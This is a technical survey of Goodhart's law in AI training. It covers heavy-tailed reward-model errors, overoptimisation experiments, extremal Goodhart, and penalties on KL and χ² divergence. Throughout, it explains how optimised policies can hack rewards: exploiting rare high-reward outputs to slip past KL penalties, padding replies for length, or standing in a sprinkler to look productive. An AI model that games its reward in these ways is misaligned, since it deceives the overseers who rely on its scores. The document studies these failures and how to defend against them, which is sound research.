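El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined the correlation between the proxy and the true objective among the options with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation disappears, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further optimisation harmful. The correlation can turn negative when the proxy's errors follow a power law. A worse option needs a larger error to pass a high threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error exceeds it on average. Among the options that pass, the worst therefore tend to score highest.

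A high overall correlation between the proxy and the true objective does little to prevent errors of this kind. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, a designer whose proxy has a correlation of 0.99 shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 14% of candidates. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, base their definitions mainly on what happens to the true objective. In their benign case the correlation disappears but the true objective still approaches its maximum. In the weak case its expected value stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The two sets of definitions can give the same situation different labels:

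| True objective and error | Expected true objective under ever stricter selection | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Bounded objective, exponential error | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded objective, power-law error | Rises, then returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Heaviest error tails on the worst options | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

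In the first three rows, the error is independent of the true objective. Whenever that holds, keeping only the options above some proxy score can't do worse than choosing at random, because a better option is always at least as likely to pass the cutoff as a worse one.

That dependence can be simple. Gui and colleagues showed that normal errors are enough if they vary most among bad replies. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With normal scores, wrong answers that score lower on average but vary more catch up when the number of samples reaches roughly

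$$e^{k^2/2},$$

where $k$ is the gap between the two mean scores divided by the gap between the two standard deviations. Suppose that correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, they catch up at about 3,000 samples. If it is 1.5, they catch up at about 7.

Dependence between the error and the true value can reverse the usual effect of the tail. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the options with the largest errors have the lowest true values, and the true objective falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Knowing how heavy the tail is therefore isn't enough to predict how the true objective will change without also knowing which options have the large errors.

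### Why a KL penalty can fail

Engineers use a penalty on KL divergence partly to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed errors can defeat it. Take the distribution of rewards under the reference policy and raise the probability of a reward above some very high level $t$ to $c/t$. This increases the average reward by about $c$ or more. For large $t$ the divergence is approximately

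$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(X > t)}.$$

Let $c = 10$. If $P(X > t) = t^{-3}$, the divergence is 0.15 nats at $t = 1000$ and 0.0003 nats at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. At the larger $t$, the policy behaves normally 99.999% of the time and produces something with an enormous reward in the remaining cases. This raises the average reward by at least 10 points for almost no penalty. If those enormous rewards are error, the true objective has hardly changed. With an exponential tail, $P(X > t) = e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either value of $t$.

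Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist, but they don't claim that training will necessarily find them. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true objective, and that objective has no upper limit, the best policy achieves more and more of it as engineers relax the penalty.

Capping the reward also prevents the failure, but it can remove the distinction between bad outcomes and much worse ones. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Zhang and colleagues replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. Its second-order version is $\ln \sum_x \pi(x)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$. In the power-law example, this is 11.5 nats at $t = 1000$ and 18.4 nats at a million, so the penalty grows as the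 policy relies on rarer rewards. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the true objective than a KL penalty did.

### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, Starling's scores looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, while adding 13 nats of KL divergence.

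Later measurements mostly agree. *BEACON* (2025) found that another reward model's scores were approximately normal for both correct and incorrect replies, though this varied by question. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), the top fifth of a reward model's scores fitted a normal curve in nine cases drawn from a mathematics contest, while the rest of the distribution was lopsided and had several peaks. However, a large search selects from the top thousandth, which is much further into the tail. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports scores skewed towards the high end in every reward model it covers, but a skewed distribution doesn't necessarily have a heavy tail, as the exponential distribution shows.

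Such measurements are easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated a tail index, which is positive for heavy tails, for the toxicity of text from four language models. The raw toxicity probabilities gave indices between 0.9 and 1.2, but they fitted the assumed tail model poorly because probabilities can't exceed 1 and can bunch up below that limit. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, the index was between −0.18 and zero, which indicates light tails. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model appeared to change the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

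Converting scores to log-odds also preserves their order, so best-of-$n$ would pick the same reply either way. Whether the raw scores have a heavy tail therefore can't by itself determine how best-of-$n$ performs. The tail matters more in reinforcement learning, which maximises the average score.

Light-tailed scores haven't prevented failures in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising hard against a reward model eventually lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if the model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true objective. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of it.

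Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 replies per question. In six of them, the top-scoring eighth of replies were correct less often than replies overall. All six involved writing short Python programs. In one, which used a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

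The spread of the top scores did not help predict where limiting $n$ would improve results. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one, was 0.36, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Checking whether the top-scoring replies were correct gave an AUROC of 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy gave 0.97, but both methods need known correct answers.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gui and colleagues' results give little support to the first claim, since 59 of the 65 combinations showed no such reversal among the top replies. Their results fit the second claim better, because the researchers proved that no finite set of replies can rule out a decline at a larger $n$. A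 fault confined to the top thousandth of scores would affect about 3% of selections at $n = 32$ and nearly all of them at $n = 10{,}000$.

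## Extremal Goodhart and the limits of the observed range

A proxy can agree well with the true objective on ordinary solutions and fail on the highest-scoring ones. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, named this failure extremal Goodhart in 2017. On his account, a proxy may reach its extreme values only in unusual circumstances, where what people learned from ordinary cases no longer applies. For example, height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so extrapolating from ordinary heights would have greatly overestimated his ability to play.

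### Two ways for the relation to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. One is model insufficiency, in which the proxy is a simplification that is accurate only where the designers collected their data. For a state $s$ with true value $G(s)$, the proxy is

$$M(s) = G(s) + G'(s),$$

where $G'$ is an error that depends on the state (not a derivative). This can happen when someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region.

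Suppose that the quality of a reply of $L$ hundred words is $L - 0.1L^2$, and that the designers have only seen replies of up to 100 words. The best straight line through their data is about $0.9L + 0.017$, which is off by at most 0.017 in that range. At 500 words, quality peaks at 2.5, but the line predicts 4.5. At 1,000 words, quality is back to zero, but the line predicts 9.

The other form is a change of regime, in which the relation itself differs from one region to another:

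$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a. \end{cases}$$

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the same reading corresponds to more damage than before. If $x$ and $y$ are constants, the formula describes a single jump. With $x = 0$, $y = -5$ and $a = 10$, raising the proxy from 10 to 11 lowers the true value from 10 to 6, and the true value doesn't return to 10 until the proxy reaches 15.

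Better modelling can fix model insufficiency. In the reply-length example, precise enough measurements would reveal the curve even below 100 words. But a perfect description of the region below $a$ contains no information about what happens above $a$.

### A correlation cut off at a boundary

Garrabrant also gave a mathematical example, which can be worked through with numbers. Let the proxy $U$ and the true objective $V$ be normal variables with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose only points within a distance of 3 from the origin are possible. This removes about 3% of the points, and the correlation among the rest is still 0.77.

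Without the boundary, points with a proxy score of $u$ would have an average true value of $0.8u$, but the boundary keeps $V$ from exceeding $\sqrt{9-u^2}$, which falls to 0 as $u$ approaches 3.

| Proxy score | Share of points scoring higher | Average true value, no boundary | Average true value, with boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 7 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.1 | 1 in 130 | 1.68 | 1.45 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 2.00 | 1.28 |
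| 2.8 | 1 in 90,000 | 2.24 | 0.85 |
| 2.9 | 1 in 1.1 million | 2.32 | 0.58 |

An optimiser that draws about 130 points and keeps the one with the highest proxy score will typically do well on both variables. One that draws a million points will typically end up with a lower true value than one that draws seven. As the number of draws grows, the point it keeps approaches $U = 3$ and $V = 0$, because no other possible point has a proxy score of 3.

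The boundary's shape matters as much as its presence. If the possible points formed a square, with each variable between −3 and 3, the average true value at $U = 3$ would be 2.23, and selecting for extreme values of $U$ would do little harm.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a boundary of this kind in the training of legal reasoning models. As training pushed replies up to the token limit, the values of one text measure, which depended mostly on length, clustered near 1.0. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The true reward had stayed near zero throughout, so it failed to improve rather than declined.

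### What proxy scores alone can reveal

Under the optimizer's curse, the relation between the proxy and the true objective holds at every score, and selection favours options whose errors inflate their scores, whereas under extremal Goodhart the relation changes at extreme scores, so a lower-scoring option can be the better choice. Heavy-tailed errors can also make further selection harmful, as Maier and colleagues note, so a decline in the true objective doesn't prove that the relation has changed.

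An observer who sees only proxy scores can't tell whether the true objective is still rising with the proxy or has started to fall. The true objective could be $0.8U$ at every proxy score $U$, or it could be $0.8U$ up to $U = 2$ and fall after that. The same list of proxy scores is compatible with both, so no statistic computed from the list can distinguish them.

Proxy scores sometimes reveal a boundary. In the circular example, the best of a million draws scores about 2.9, compared with about 4.8 if there were no boundary. But the scores also level off near 3 in the square example, where the true objective does well.

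According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises the proxy score it gives, while true performance improves for a time and then often declines. Testing the reward model beforehand on replies with known human preferences helps only a little. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy on such tests and the quality of the resulting policy, and models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. To detect a decline, engineers have to measure the true objective on some of the high-scoring solutions.

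### Disputes over the categories

Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme has two categories besides regressional and extremal Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher changes the marks on a test. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the metric.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. It argues that a proxy with an imperfect but steady relation to the goal works as well at the top of the scale as anywhere else, so it hasn't ceased to be a good measure. The post also calls the adversarial category too broad, and complains that the scheme defines some categories statistically and another in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap and that none are missing. The writer had come to accept this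 mix as probably the best anyone can do.

David Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already described the adversarial category as less clear than the others. He also argued that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

The objection to the regressional category is a good one if the purpose is to decide what to do. A designer should correct the estimate and still pick the top option if the relation between the proxy and the goal stays steady, but should stop earlier if that relation changes.

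Later authors have also defined the categories differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* calls a failure regressional when the correlation weakens under optimisation pressure, and extremal only when further optimisation makes the outcome worse. Its example of a regressional failure is a coding agent that makes a program so fast that nobody can maintain it. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call this extremal, because the relation between speed and quality has changed.

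Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. The failure is extremal if longer answers really are better up to a point and the reward model keeps favouring length beyond it. The failure is causal if informative answers merely happen to be long, because padding an answer then doesn't improve it at any length. A reward model's scores could look the same in both cases.

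### The reward-model experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as a policy optimises against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

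The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-$n$ peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The score returns to its starting value of zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

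If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for instance, best-of-$n$ does best with about 1,400 samples and loses all its gains at about 200 billion. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score declined more slowly. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

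Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, partly by elimination. Independent normal noise can't make the expected gold score fall while the proxy rises, so a decline requires either a different kind of noise or a different mechanism. They thought optimisation had probably moved the replies outside the reward model's training distribution, where its scores were less reliable. On this reading, $\beta$ measures extremal Goodhart, while regressional Goodhart appears in the gap between $\alpha$ and the steeper rise of the proxy score.

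### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Performance can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. Performance rose, then fell as the divergence grew, and in runs that allowed a large divergence it often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three training methods.

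Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially their formula for best-of-$n$. The decline is therefore better established than its exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed how such training can favour replies that nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, and one person preferred A to B while another preferred B to A. The training objective depends only on how likely the policy is to give A relative to B, so a policy that splits its replies evenly between A and B scores no better than one that always gives C.

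If unfamiliar replies cause the decline, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest replies should reduce it. Gao and colleagues worked out how much. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, that the constants stay the same and that the distances add up. The total is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k.$$

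The extra term contains $\beta$ but not $\alpha$, so retraining should reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. Each additional round should also help less, since $\ln k$ rises by 0.69 with the second round and by only 0.29 with the fourth.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small language model and a gold reward model in place of people. The decline shrank from round to round, most gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small decline remained after four. This fits the extremal explanation but isn't a clean test, because by far the best results came from combining the data from all rounds, which gave the reward model more data as well as more recent data.

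Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the same rise and fall a winner's curse, which is closer to the optimizer's curse than to a change of regime. They prove that for best-of-$n$ and similar methods, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

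Their theorem depends only on the average true reward at each level of the proxy. Suppose that a reply's true reward equals its proxy percentile, except in the top 1%, where it is zero. The expected true reward of the best of $n$ is then

$$\int_0^{0.99} u \cdot nu^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}.$$

This is 0.49 for a single reply, 0.81 for $n = 10$, 0.36 for $n = 100$ and almost zero for $n = 1000$. The result is the same whether the top 1% contains a strange new kind of reply or ordinary bad replies with unusually large errors, so we can't tell from the curve whether Gao and colleagues were right about the cause.

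An imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that scores every reply too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, replies have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy learns about them from $M$ comparisons. If each reply has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt, the average gain from a divergence of $K$ nats is at most

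$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies and carry no information about any others. Beyond a certain point, a larger divergence therefore can't help.

They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$. If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase would raise the peak by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

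The true rewards in this model follow the same distribution everywhere, so there is no change of regime. The number of replies someone has compared limits the improvement. The extent of the data is therefore central even if Gao and colleagues were wrong about why the gold score falls.

### When every new point is outside the range

For a single variable such as length, the observed range runs from the shortest example to the longest. With many variables, almost every example is unusual in some respect. If a reply has 1,000 independent features and each has a 99% chance of being within its usual range, the chance that all 1,000 are is about 1 in 23,000.

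The convex hull is a common way to extend the idea of a range to many dimensions. It is the smallest region that contains all the observed points and the straight line segment between any two points in the region. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the observed points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses "interpolation" for a new point inside the hull and "extrapolation" for one outside it.

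When points are drawn uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions, a theorem shows that, as $d$ grows, a new point is almost certain to fall inside the convex hull of the existing points if there are more than $2^{d/2}/d$ of them, and almost certain to fall outside if there are fewer. The threshold is about 51 points in 20 dimensions and 11 trillion in 100.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that a trained network uses to represent an image, kept a random selection of them and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

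| Numbers kept | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR (small photos) | ImageNet (large photos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Neural networks classify new images of these kinds well, so being outside the convex hull can't be enough to make a learned relation fail. If "outside the observed range" meant outside the hull, it would apply to nearly every reply a language model writes, good or bad, and extremal Goodhart would yield no specific predictions.

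Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but objects to the choice of coordinates. If two observed points lie on a curved road, a house halfway along the road is between them when distance is measured by road, but it is outside their convex hull, which is the straight line joining them. He compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer and found that 4 to 8 were enough to preserve its accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In that smaller space, most test images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

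He also found that distance to the nearest training image was a better guide to whether the network classified an image correctly than being inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, but being inside was not a reliable guide. An image inside the hull but far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified, while one just outside but close to a training image was likely to be classified correctly.

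A usable definition of range therefore needs a set of features, a distance and a limit. If $\phi(x)$ lists the features of a solution, and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are solutions for which the designers have checked the proxy against the true objective, the range could be

$$\Big\{x : \min_i \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert \le \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

Only solutions on which someone has compared the proxy with the true objective should count as observed. A language model may have read billions of pages, but without that comparison they provide no evidence that the two agree. The features also have to include whatever could break the relation between the proxy and the true objective. If $\phi$ measures length and vocabulary but not accuracy, a reply full of invented facts can be very close to an honest one. Bonnasse-Gahot's test images came from the same source as the training images, whereas an optimiser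 searches for high scores and may find the reply with invented facts.

The limit $\varepsilon$ depends on how much error the designers can tolerate. In the earlier reply-length example, the straight line stays within 0.1 of the true quality up to about 154 words, so $\varepsilon$ could be 54 words. If their measurements below 100 words are too noisy to show the curve, the designers can find $\varepsilon$ only by checking some longer replies.

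## Policies outside the distribution on which the score was checked

When designers choose a proxy to score a policy that acts over many steps, they usually have some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as human driving, and the proxy is reliable at most on that behaviour. A trained policy can depart from that behaviour by taking unusual actions in familiar situations, reaching situations that ordinary behaviour rarely leads to, or combining familiar actions into an unfamiliar sequence.

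### Actions, states and trajectories

Suppose a delivery robot travels beside a canal. At each step it either goes straight or swerves into the water, where it stays. The chance of swerving at each step is 0.1% under the reference policy and 2% under the trained policy. Both robots almost always go straight, so the policies look alike at any single step, and the KL divergence between them is only 0.04 nats. But after 100 steps, the reference robot has a 10% chance of being in the canal and the trained robot has an 87% chance.

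The occupancy measure captures this difference. It is the share of time a policy spends in each state $s$ taking each action $a$, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(\pi \text{ is in } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ at step } t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. A robot that swerves with probability $p$ is still on the path after $t$ steps with probability $(1-p)^t$, so its share of time on the path is $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reference robot spends 9% of its time in the canal and the trained robot spends 66%.

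Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step left patients' typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

The occupancy measure ignores the order of events. Suppose one robot picks between two routes at random for every delivery, while another picks a route at random on its first day and keeps to it. Averaged over many runs, both spend half their time on each route. But the first robot would make 30 deliveries in a row by the same route only about once in 540 million attempts, so the second robot's trajectories are far outside the first one's distribution.

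For a chatbot, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of words leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two policies' occupancy measures therefore equals the KL divergence between their action distributions, summed over the reply. They expected the two to differ for models trained over several turns or with tools. The equality still holds if the state is the full record of the session, but it can fail if the state is the set of files on a computer, because many different sessions can end with the same files.

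### Defining a proxy and reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure to define a reasonable proxy. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average of $R$ over $\mu_\pi$. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0,$$

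where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's occupancy measure and the $\sigma$s are standard deviations under it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

The correlation requirement excludes scores such as the negative of the true reward, which would also make things worse if maximised but would not normally be called a proxy. The definition allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in places the reference policy never visits. It also covers learned reward models, because a model whose mean squared error on reference behaviour is at most a tenth of the variance of the true reward has a correlation of at least 0.9 with that reward.

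This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of reward hacking. A chatbot that doubled its proxy score without getting any better or worse wouldn't count. Because the definition compares a policy with the reference policy, one that exploits a loophole but still outperforms a poor reference policy doesn't count either.

### A floor under the true reward

How far the occupancy measure has moved limits how much damage optimisation can do. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the movement with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

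$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a))^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

Let $g$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy and $g_{\text{true}}$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. If the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, then

$$g_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

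To prove this, let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, measured in standard deviations from their reference means. The difference $\tilde Z - rZ$ has mean zero under the reference policy and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1 - r^2$. Its mean under the new policy is therefore $\sum(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})(\tilde Z - rZ)$. This sum is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and rearranging gives the result.

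Suppose $r = 0.9$ and training has raised the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 5, the true reward has risen by at least $(2 - \sqrt{0.19 \times 5})/0.9 = 1.1$ standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the lower bound is −0.2, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a tighter floor by finding the lowest true reward the correlation allows. For a proxy gain of $g$ standard deviations, this floor is $rg - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2 - g^2)}$. The table compares the two floors for $r = 0.9$ and $g = 2$.

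| χ² | Floor from Laidlaw and colleagues | Tighter floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.25 | +1.80 |
| 5 | +1.14 | +1.36 |
| 10 | +0.69 | +0.73 |
| 25 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 100 | −2.62 | −2.47 |

A proxy gain of 2 requires a χ² of at least 4. Both lower bounds on the improvement reach zero when χ² is about 21, so the tighter bound guarantees a larger improvement, but the policy still can't move any further before the guarantee ends.

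The χ² divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling grows quickly with $n$. It is $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$ when no two replies tie. With normally distributed proxy scores and $r = 0.9$, Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on the true reward is 0.7 standard deviations above average for the best of 10 replies and 0.6 below average for the best of 100. The best of 100 will often still be a good reply. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, its expected true reward would be 2.3 standard deviations above average. The bound is lower because it has to hold for every true reward with the same correlation, including one that is very low where the proxy is highest.

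The theorem uses χ² because it is much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare actions. If training makes an action $e^d$ times as likely, the action's contribution to the KL average grows in proportion to $d$, but its contribution to χ² grows in proportion to $e^d$. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in 100 gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a χ² of 100. χ² is always at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} - 1$, so a divergence of 10 nats implies a χ² of at least 22,000. With $r = 0.9$, the proxy would then have to rise by at least 65 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

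### Why penalties on actions give no such guarantee

Most penalties in use compare the actions two policies would take in each state, then average over the states that the new policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in every environment, whatever its weight. The result covers KL, χ² and all other f-divergences.

Their counterexample has four states, which we can picture as rooms. A machine that starts in room A or B stays there. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B, and the proxy matches it in both. In room C the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1, and in room D the values are reversed. A one-way door leads from C to D. The reference policy spends 37.5% of its time in each of A and B and 12.5% in each of C and D, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between the proxy and the true reward.

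With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reference policy goes through the door on 1% of its steps in C. A policy that goes through on 2% of them raises the proxy by 0.083 and lowers the true reward by the same amount, while the average KL divergence between the two policies' actions is 0.0003 nats. If $\gamma$ is 0.9999 and the two probabilities are 0.01% and 0.02%, the true reward still falls by 0.083, but the divergence is only 0.000003 nats. With a fixed penalty weight, a long enough horizon can therefore make the penalty negligible. A penalty on actions can still work well in a particular task, as it did in traffic.

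### Results in five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic simulator and four other tasks. In glucose control, the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health risk. In pandemic control, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political consequences. The chatbot's proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and its true reward comes from a reward model with 8 billion. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid world, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

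The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
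| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising occupancy helped most in glucose control. The KL penalty on actions prevented disaster but left patients no better off than the reference policy did, whereas the χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement. In pandemic control, no penalised policy came close to the one trained on the true reward. The best penalised result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone, so χ² isn't always the better choice.

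For the chatbot, penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same, so the comparison is only between KL and χ². GPT-4o mini compared the trained chatbots' replies with the reference policy's. With the χ² penalty, it chose the trained chatbot's replies between 52% and 54% of the time in each of the five runs. With the KL penalty, the rate ranged from 12% to 54% because one run ended in reward hacking.

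These figures make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to pick its best strength. In traffic, a χ² penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave −54.35, nearly as bad as no penalty. Designers who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, and the theoretical value depends on a correlation they can only estimate.

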